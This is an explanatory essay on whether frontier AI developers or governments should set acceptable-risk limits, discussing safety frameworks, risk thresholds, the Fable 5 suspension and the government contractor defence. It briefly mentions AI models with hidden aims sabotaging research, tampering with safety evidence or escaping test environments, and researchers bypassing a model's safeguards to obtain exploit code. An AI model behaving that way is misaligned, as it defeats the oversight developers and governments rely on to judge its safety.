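# Who decides how much risk a frontier AI model may carry: developers as state contractors or as independent authorities

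## The decisions at stake and who can make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop these models. Every few months, a developer has a new one and must decide whether it is safe enough to train further, use inside the company, release or sell to a military. Governments care about these decisions because they are responsible for public safety and want to use the models in their own work. People disagree about whether the company should make these decisions, the government should, or the two should divide them.

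The question became urgent in 2026, when models began to rival expert hackers and the US government twice acted against a developer's judgement of risk. In March the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on military use. In June a government order led Anthropic to withdraw a new model. The government's wider role in reviewing models before release was still unsettled, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

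Some definitions of a frontier model refer to danger as well as ability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied the term to highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, and they wanted precautions to begin before anyone had found a dangerous one. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

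### Catastrophic risk and security risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a scale far beyond ordinary product failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that developers increasingly agree that they should prepare for weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and models that act against human intentions.

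The concern about weapons is that a model could supply scarce knowledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that would significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. It sets a higher threshold for models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon. The concern about cyberattacks is that a model could find and exploit software flaws for people who lack the skill, or strike many essential services at once.

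Loss of control is harder to assess because it has no historical precedent. Anthropic's policy covers one fairly concrete route to it. AI companies use their own models heavily in research, so a model with hidden aims could influence how its developer trains the next model or tamper with the evidence the developer uses to judge whether its models are safe.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary enough to affect a decision. The Frontier Model Forum means severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars, and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 2,000 people would qualify under the UK register but might not under Anthropic's policy. A developer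 and a government could therefore mean different things when they call a model free of catastrophic risk.

Security risk concerns who controls the model. The most familiar danger is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Relying on a company's model is also a security risk because it makes a military dependent on the company. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. A developer may regard its ability to switch off a misused model as a safeguard, but that ability is a vulnerability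 for a commander in the middle of an operation. If a contract specifies who can switch the model off, it also determines whose view of the risk prevails.

### Four decisions

Public arguments about whether a model is "safe" often merge four decisions: whether to train it or use it internally, whether to release it, what customers may do with it, and how well the developer must guard it.

**Training and internal use.** A model can do harm before any customer has access to it. It may break out of a test environment, thieves may copy it, or it may sabotage research that staff assign to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one decision about such risks. The company had suffered a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking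 abilities. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

**Release.** A developer can release a model to everyone, to a few customers or to nobody, and can release it in more than one version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. By late November, Anthropic had paused the general release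 of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer that pauses general release may still train the models or use them itself.

**Permitted use.** Once a customer has a model, someone must decide what the customer may do with it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was about this decision. Anthropic was already supplying its model to the military and was willing to continue. But it would not accept a contract permitting "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Rosen explains in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

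**Guarding the model.** Developers must also decide which attackers to defend against, since protection against a lone criminal costs much less than protection against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft at the lowest capability threshold. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends much more, including controls on the developer's own staff, even the chief executive. Developers can change which attackers they defend against. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the security standard it was then adopting. Poor security can undo the other three decisions, because a thief has no reason to respect a developer's limits on release or use.

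### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and when it would stop. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and by November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most have an "if-then" structure. If a model crosses a capability threshold by becoming able to do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Several governments have drawn on these frameworks for their laws, but each developer writes its own framework and can change it. GovAI, a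 research institute, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version of its framework with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

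A usage policy is a set of contract terms that forbid customers from using a model in certain ways, covering both everyday and catastrophic abuses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarises the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. That version has a new section that brings together rules against fake accounts, fabricated news sites and similar deception, and it adds controls for cases in which the company's model takes physical actions on its own. When the customer is a government, the usage policy can conflict with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. The clause replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with the law, so its effect depends on what the law covers. Rosen argues that US law leaves significant gaps on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, that companies have tried to fill these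 gaps with usage policies, and that contracts are a poor substitute for rules made by public institutions.

### Four powers over each decision

Different people can hold different powers over the same decision. Someone estimates the risk by testing the model and judging how likely it is to cause harm. Someone sets the limit on how much risk is acceptable in return for the expected benefits. Someone checks whether the developer stays within that limit, and someone can stop the activity if it does not.

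In June 2026 several parties held these powers over the release of Fable 5. Before the launch, Anthropic tested the model's safeguards with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and judged them strong enough. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed them, getting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

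No one had set a limit in advance, and Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they should act. The company reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying such a strict standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but by its account the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders had little to weigh against the company's case. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on June 30.

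Anthropic objected to the limit and the procedure, not to the power to stop a release itself. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a transparent process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

The powers also depend on one another. A government that can halt a release but relies on the developer's tests may not know when to act. A developer that grades its own compliance can fail to enforce a strict limit without anyone outside noticing. Inside companies, the same people or close colleagues often hold several of these powers. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a "Responsible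 Scaling Officer" decide whether it is adequate and whether development or release may proceed. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

### Three roles for a developer

A developer's role depends on who decides how much risk its models may carry. A state contractor builds to the government's specification and lets the government decide how much risk is acceptable. An independent authority sets its own risk limit and keeps to it even when the government wants a different one. A regulated firm makes its own products but must stay within limits that a public body sets and enforces.

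| Power | State contractor | Independent authority | Regulated firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk | Government, using the developer's data | Developer | Developer, subject to outside review |
| Setting the limit | Government | Developer | Public body |
| Checking compliance | Government, as customer | Developer, or reviewers it selects | Public body, or auditors it accepts |
| Stopping the activity | Government | Developer | Public body; the developer may also stop by choice |

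The state sets a limit on risk for both contractors and regulated firms, but only a regulated firm remains free to be more cautious than the state requires. A contractor can turn down a contract, but once it has accepted one, it cannot withhold the product because it has come to think the risk is too high. The White House memorandum comes close to the contractor model for national security work. In it, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including the rule that no company may be able to disable a system that US forces depend on.

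A government and a developer acting as an independent authority can disagree in two ways. The government may want the developer to go further than the developer thinks safe, as the Department of War did, and a developer that refuses usually loses business. Or the government may want the developer to hold back a model that the developer considers safe, as happened with Fable 5. Refusing in that case would mean defying a legal order, and Anthropic complied.

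Anderljung and colleagues proposed that regulated firms be subject to safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are building, and a supervisor able to punish violations, possibly with licences for releasing or even developing a model. The United States formally has no such federal licence. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump invited developers to give the government early access to some models but ruled out interpreting the order as requiring a licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

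Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. A developer acting as an independent authority must choose to withhold the model, whereas regulation is meant to work even when the developer is unwilling. Anthropic sets its own limits today, but it recommends in its safety framework that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and which arguments are good enough.

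A company can have different roles in different decisions, so an argument about who should control military use does not automatically apply to training or release. In 2026 Anthropic kept the right to pause its own development whenever it saw fit, obeyed the government on the release of Fable 5, and refused to let the Department of War set the limits on military use. According to Rosen, OpenAI accepted the Department's "any lawful purposes" clause while negotiating some safeguards of its own. In August OpenAI held back its largest training run on its own judgement.

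## What makes a risk acceptable

A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Researchers can estimate both, at least roughly, by testing a model, studying past attacks and asking experts. Deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable is a value judgement, because it means weighing the people a model might harm against the people it would help. Two experts who agree that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a deadly attack might still disagree about releasing it, and more testing would not settle their disagreement.

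*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the trade-offs behind any limit on risk. Whoever sets the limit must decide how much benefit justifies a given harm, and how much money and time developers should spend on reducing the risk further. They must also decide whether, when the estimates are uncertain, it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one. A person who mainly fears approving a dangerous model will set a stricter limit, to leave a margin of safety.

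Value judgements affect the estimate too. Researchers must first choose which harms to count, over what period and in which places. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning but could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Researchers must also choose what to compare the new model with. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI but very little compared with a rival's model that is already on sale. An organisation that only supplies the estimate can therefore influence the decision.

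Neither a developer nor a government can easily produce the estimate alone. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm at which an activity may go ahead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks instead describe what a model can do, such as help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

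Capabilities are only a rough guide to risk. The danger from a model that can explain how to make a toxin also depends on who can use it, how many of them want to kill people and how well society can respond. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that developers who set capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants.

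| | Risk threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Probability of a stated harm | What the model can do |
| Evidence needed | Estimates of attackers, defences, access and damage, as well as the model's abilities | Tests of the model |
| Main strength | Refers directly to harm | Easier to measure |
| Main weakness | Estimates are unreliable | May be set at the wrong level of risk |

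Some laws also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is easy to measure but a very crude guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

Their main proposal is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or developer would first choose a limit on the risk of a given harm. Researchers would then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and estimate the probability of each step. From this they would work out which capability would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Staff could then make most decisions by testing for the capability.

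To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten groups a year try to kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. A new model that raised each group's chance to 1 in 10,000 would raise the yearly chance to about 1 in 1,000, an increase of about 9 in 10,000. If the limit allowed an increase of only 1 in 10,000, the capability would have to trigger safeguards that removed about nine-tenths of the added risk.

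Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A limit on harm keeps attention on what society cares about, whereas a limit on capabilities may target harmless ones. A common unit, such as expected deaths, allows a developer to compare biological risks with cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer to see an inconvenient estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit does not specify safeguards, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

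They also acknowledge serious problems with risk thresholds. Risk estimates for AI are unreliable, and a strict limit gives developers a reason to underestimate risk. General-purpose models also have so many uses that someone must decide which consequences a developer should answer for. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, takes a similar position. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are most directly linked to harm, but considers capability thresholds a workable compromise while the data are poor.

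Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, and recommend that developers experiment with their own in the meantime. They say regulators also have better incentives than companies, particularly when a company's activities harm people outside it. A developer collects the revenue from releasing a model, but a cyberattack or epidemic that the model enabled would mostly hurt other people. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in comparable industries (nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines), government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and firms must show that they meet the standard.

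### What has happened to the proposal

Experts have given the proposal partial support. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Developers alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
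| Governments and developers should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, developers, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | +1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | +1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | +0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

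The experts clearly rejected letting developers set the limits, but they did not want governments to set them alone either. A regulator could reconcile these views by consulting a broad panel before it sets a limit. Participants also preferred using risk thresholds directly in release decisions over using them to set capability thresholds, the use that Koessler and colleagues had considered more important. Participants from private companies averaged −0.08 on the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged +0.70.

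The survey has weaknesses as evidence. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The results show what a group of informed people thought two years ago, so they cannot establish that a panel would set better limits than a regulator.

Developers have mostly not adopted explicit limits on risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. The study covered only published commitments, so a developer could have a clearer limit that it keeps private.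 But outsiders cannot judge whether a private limit is reasonable or notice when the developer relaxes it.

Governments have not set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments said they would identify thresholds for severe risk, and 16 companies promised to set their own. No authoritative and universally accepted set had appeared by January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The EU's code of practice now calls for developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk, and California's law on frontier models defines catastrophic harm by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, but neither sets a maximum probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

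Researchers have made more progress on method. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) built on the 2024 proposal to design minimum standards that would apply to every developer and leave each free to be stricter. They measure the risk of deliberate misuse as expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted each year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. They applied the method to cyberattacks using their own illustrative figures, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number.

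### Adding up the risk from several developers

Other industries offer a starting point for choosing a limit, but their limits vary widely. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports maximum tolerances for events that kill 1,000 or more people ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The loosest limit therefore allows a million times as much risk as the strictest. Levels that regulators consider "broadly acceptable" are generally about 100 times lower than the maximum.

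Koessler and colleagues cite a similar contrast between two national authorities. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British body treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable when it set limits for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss agency set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The limits may differ partly because they cover different things, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry. Even so, a developer that wanted to follow other industries could justify almost any number in a very wide range.

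The total risk to society can also exceed the limit for one developer. Suppose that five developers each keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 a year, the loosest limit in the IAPS range. Over 20 years, that adds up to 100 developer-years of risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 1%, even though every developer stayed within its limit. To hold the combined risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, each developer would have to keep its own risk below about 1 in 50,000 a year.

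If the limit applied to each release instead of each developer, and every developer released four models a year that each added the maximum risk, the 20-year chance of an event would be about 4%. If all five developers' models shared a flaw that attackers could exploit only at the same moment, the 20-year chance would be closer to 0.2%, though the event could be much worse. Actual risk could also be lower if developers stay well within their limits, or higher if some ignore them.

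A regulator can limit the total risk instead of limiting each part separately. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launch rules once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 in a million. The government replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly their sum. A combined limit for all AI developers would need someone with authority over all of them, since no developer can limit what its rivals do. Anterola and colleagues quote both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying that society's safety also depends on what other developers do.

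Many developers instead judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to an existing baseline. This can be sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the baseline rises as more models come out. If each release added 10% to the total risk, each step would look small, but eight releases would more than double the total. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a shifting baseline could hide such an increase. Koessler and colleagues add that if developers also count models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

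### Who gains and who bears the harm

A single release, with invented figures, illustrates the externality argument. The release would earn a firm $10 billion and bring $20 billion in benefits to other people, but it has a 3% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The firm can lose at most $200 billion, because that is all it is worth. The government counts all the benefits, because they arise at home, but only the 30% of the harm that would fall within its borders.

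| Decision-maker | Benefits counted | Harm counted if disaster happens | Expected harm at 3% | Expected result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $10bn | $200bn | $6bn | Gain of $4bn | Release |
| National government | $30bn | $600bn | $18bn | Gain of $12bn | Approve |
| Society worldwide | $30bn | $2,000bn | $60bn | Loss of $30bn | Do not release |

All three use the same probability estimate but disagree because they count different gains and losses. The developer ignores most of the harm, as the externality argument predicts, but letting the government decide instead does not prevent the release. Either can make a decision that is reasonable from its own point of view and bad for the world.

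Society should refuse to release the model if the chance of disaster is above 1.5%. The firm would refuse only above 5%, when its expected loss would exceed $10 billion, so the two disagree only between those limits. With these figures the government's limit is also 5%, because it counts three times as much harm as the firm does but also three times as much benefit. Counting more of the harm makes a decision-maker more cautious only if it does not count proportionately more of the benefit. Koessler and colleagues' claim that regulators have better incentives than companies is therefore plausible but depends on the case.

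The government's approval also depends on where the benefits go. If only 30% of the $20 billion in outside benefits stayed in the country, the government would count $16 billion in total benefits against $18 billion in expected harm and refuse approval. A country with a leading developer is more likely to approve a risky release than one that would share the harm but gain little. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may need to count harm anywhere in the world because developers sell their services globally. A national regulator would do this only if a law or an international agreement required it.

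The firm's decision depends on how much it can lose. A firm with more than about $333 billion at stake would refuse the release, so a small developer has a weaker financial reason for caution than a very large one. A law requiring the firm to insure against the full harm would also deter the release, since a fair premium would be about $60 billion. The example assumes that the firm cares only about money, but its leaders might refuse a profitable release because they care about other people or fear being among the victims.

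Decision-makers can reasonably consider more than expected losses. The calculation counts a 3% chance of losing $2 trillion the same as a certain loss of $60 billion, but many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which society might not recover. Some regulators set disproportionately strict limits for larger accidents. Giving large disasters this extra weight would strengthen the case against the release. The calculation also converts deaths, lost rights and scientific advances into dollars, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to price.

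Refusing the release would also achieve less if a rival were about to release a similar model. If the disaster would probably happen anyway, refusing mainly gives the $10 billion to the competitor. This is a real argument for releasing, but every developer can make it. To remove it, a limit has to bind all of them, not just the firm that sets it.

Externalities can also make a firm too cautious. Suppose another release would earn the firm $1 billion and give other people $50 billion in benefits, perhaps by helping them repair insecure software. It has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, all of which the firm would have to pay for. The firm expects a net loss of $1 billion, so it doesn't release the model, although society as a whole would expect a net gain of $49 billion. Governments can make the same mistake if officials expect blame for a disaster but little credit for benefits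 that people never notice.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

One objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 3%, 0.3% or 30%. Insurers can test a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI researchers cannot do this, because the catastrophes they are trying to predict have not happened. Nor can researchers wait for enough catastrophes to test their predictions, since the predictions are meant to help prevent them.

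A good safety record would not provide the evidence quickly either. Suppose five developers operated for 20 years without a catastrophe. If the risk had been constant and independent throughout, this record would show with 95% confidence only that each developer's risk was below about 3% a year, which is 300 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Regulators could not confirm from experience that developers were meeting the limit, and would have to rely on models of how a catastrophe might happen.

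Each of these risk models covers only some scenarios, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Most also assume that the steps of an attack are independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is often good at the others. For example, if an AI model has an even chance of completing each of three steps, an attack succeeds one time in eight when the steps are independent, but half the time when success at one step guarantees success at the rest.

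Developers could also take advantage of the uncertainty. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues worried about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (+1.23), but more about companies playing down risks to stay within the limits (+1.44). A precise number can make a doubtful estimate look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require developers to bring in outside assessors, perhaps having different assessors assess separate steps of an attack so that no one can easily steer the final result.

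Jackson and colleagues reply to the broader objection by arguing that risk models need to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not predict the future perfectly. Researchers can report ranges instead of single figures and compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Rough estimates can be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and figures from the upper end of the range.

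A developer that releases a model has judged some level of risk acceptable, whether or not it has calculated that level. Using a capability threshold also permits some risk. If the developer doesn't state the level as a number, its judgement is harder for other people to examine.

These replies justify making and publishing estimates, but not basing a decision on them alone. In the example of the $2 trillion disaster, the right decision for society depends on whether the probability is above or below 1.5%, and current methods are unlikely to be that precise. Even for cybercrime, which happens every day, one estimate of the worldwide damage that Anterola and colleagues cite ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

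A threshold could instead trigger closer scrutiny, an idea the surveyed experts strongly supported (+1.49). The final decision would still involve a value judgement. If researchers put the chance of the $2 trillion disaster between 0.5% and 5%, releasing the model would look worthwhile at the low end and reckless at the high end, so whoever chose which end to use would effectively decide whether to release it.

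## The developer as a state contractor

A state contractor lets its customer, the government, decide how much risk a product may carry. Officials specify what the product must do, inspect what the firm builds, and accept or reject it. If they accept it, the government decides how to use it. The firm can decline the work at the outset, and it should tell the government about any dangers it discovers. In return, it may not have to pay for harm that results from the government's choices.

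People usually defend the contractor role by appealing to the authority of elected governments. But the role also depends on the assumption that the government actually decides what it is getting. American courts have had to examine that assumption closely because a contractor's legal protection depends on it.

### The government contractor defence

In April 1983 a US Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He argued that the emergency hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut if the aircraft was submerged. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

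The Supreme Court, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), held by five votes to four that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to those specifications; and
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court then sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky failed this test.

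Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, started from a federal statute that prevents people from suing the government over its officials' policy judgements. Choosing a military design is one of those judgements, since it can mean accepting less safety for more combat effectiveness. If victims could sue the contractor over the same choice, contractors would raise their prices to cover the damages, and the government would end up paying for a decision that Congress had protected. Requiring approved specifications ensures that an official considered the feature in dispute. Requiring a warning removes a firm's incentive to hide a danger, since disclosing it might lose the firm the contract and hiding it would otherwise carry no penalty.

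Scalia gave two examples of cases that this reasoning does not cover. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can include a safety feature that state law requires and still meet the contract.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that the defence protects a contractor who missed the defect too, however obvious it was. This is a serious weakness for AI, because developers often discover a model's dangerous abilities only by looking for them. A rule that requires firms to disclose only what they know gives them little reason to look. Other critics object that judges created the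 defence without a statute behind it. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) recounts that many of them have noted that Scalia usually opposed such lawmaking.

The Supreme Court took a narrow view of the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). A Taliban operative working for a military contractor, Fluor, had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier sue Fluor. It explained that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the lawsuit is about. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept as a result.

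### Who approved the design of a commercial model?

A developer trains a frontier model mainly for civilian customers, and the government adopts it later. Suppose a military analyst asks such a model to summarise reports about a building that is in fact a clinic, and the model describes it as a weapons store. The government chose to use the model, but neither its officials nor the developer chose that error, which arose from training.

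Sikorsky's engineers could show an official a drawing of the hatch, but a developer has no comparable drawing of a model's tendency to misread documents. The developer can show test results, and officials can demand a certain accuracy, but this is like specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity, which sets the result and leaves the method to the manufacturer.

The table applies the reasoning of both decisions to four invented cases. Neither decision concerned software, and a court might not treat network access to a model as "military equipment".

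| Case | Who chose the harmful feature? | Developer's likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| The government uses a commercial model unchanged, and it makes a deadly error | Nobody deliberately | Weak, as with a stock helicopter |
| The government sets a required accuracy, and the developer's method of reaching it causes harm | The developer | Weak |
| The developer warns against removing a particular filter, the government orders its removal, and harm follows | The government | Strong |
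| The developer updates the model after acceptance, and the update causes harm | The developer | Weak, unless officials approved the update |

The more control a developer keeps over its safeguards, the harder it is to argue that the government chose them. A developer that wants legal protection should therefore ask officials to approve specific settings, but it then gives up some of its own judgement about risk.

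Military versions of these models may make the defence easier to use. By September 2026 the Department of War had begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If officials specify the tuning in detail, a developer could plausibly say that the government approved the resulting behaviour, but it would struggle to say so about flaws from the original commercial training.

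### Indemnity and government-owned plants

A contractor can also ask the government for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise agencies to make or change contracts outside the usual rules when this would help national defence. Under the executive orders that implement it, agencies can indemnify a contractor for losses that insurance does not cover, if they arise from risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The law does not mention AI, so an agency would have to define the hazard itself, perhaps as a cyberattack that a model carries out without instructions.

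The contractor defence blocks the victim's claim, whereas under an indemnity the victim can still win and taxpayers pay. An indemnity can weaken a firm's financial reasons for caution. The firm in the earlier $2 trillion example counted only what it could lose. With a complete indemnity it would have nothing to lose, so if it cared only about money it would release the model however likely the disaster was. A government that offers such an indemnity therefore has a strong reason to insist on controlling the risk.

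The government can get that control by owning the facility. At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, such as the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories, the government owns the site and pays the costs, while a company or university employs the staff and manages the work. The government can replace the operator and keep the laboratory. It could not do this with today's frontier developers, because they own their models and employ the people who know how to build the next ones. It would first have to buy a developer or create its own.

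### DuPont at Hanford

The best-known early example of this arrangement is the plutonium plant that the chemical company DuPont built and ran at Hanford, in Washington state, during the Second World War. It is also a rare case in which a contractor's caution clearly affected the outcome.

In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed more plutonium than anyone had ever produced. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory were working out how to make it in a nuclear reactor. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted DuPont to design, build and operate the full-scale plant because the company had long experience of constructing its own factories.

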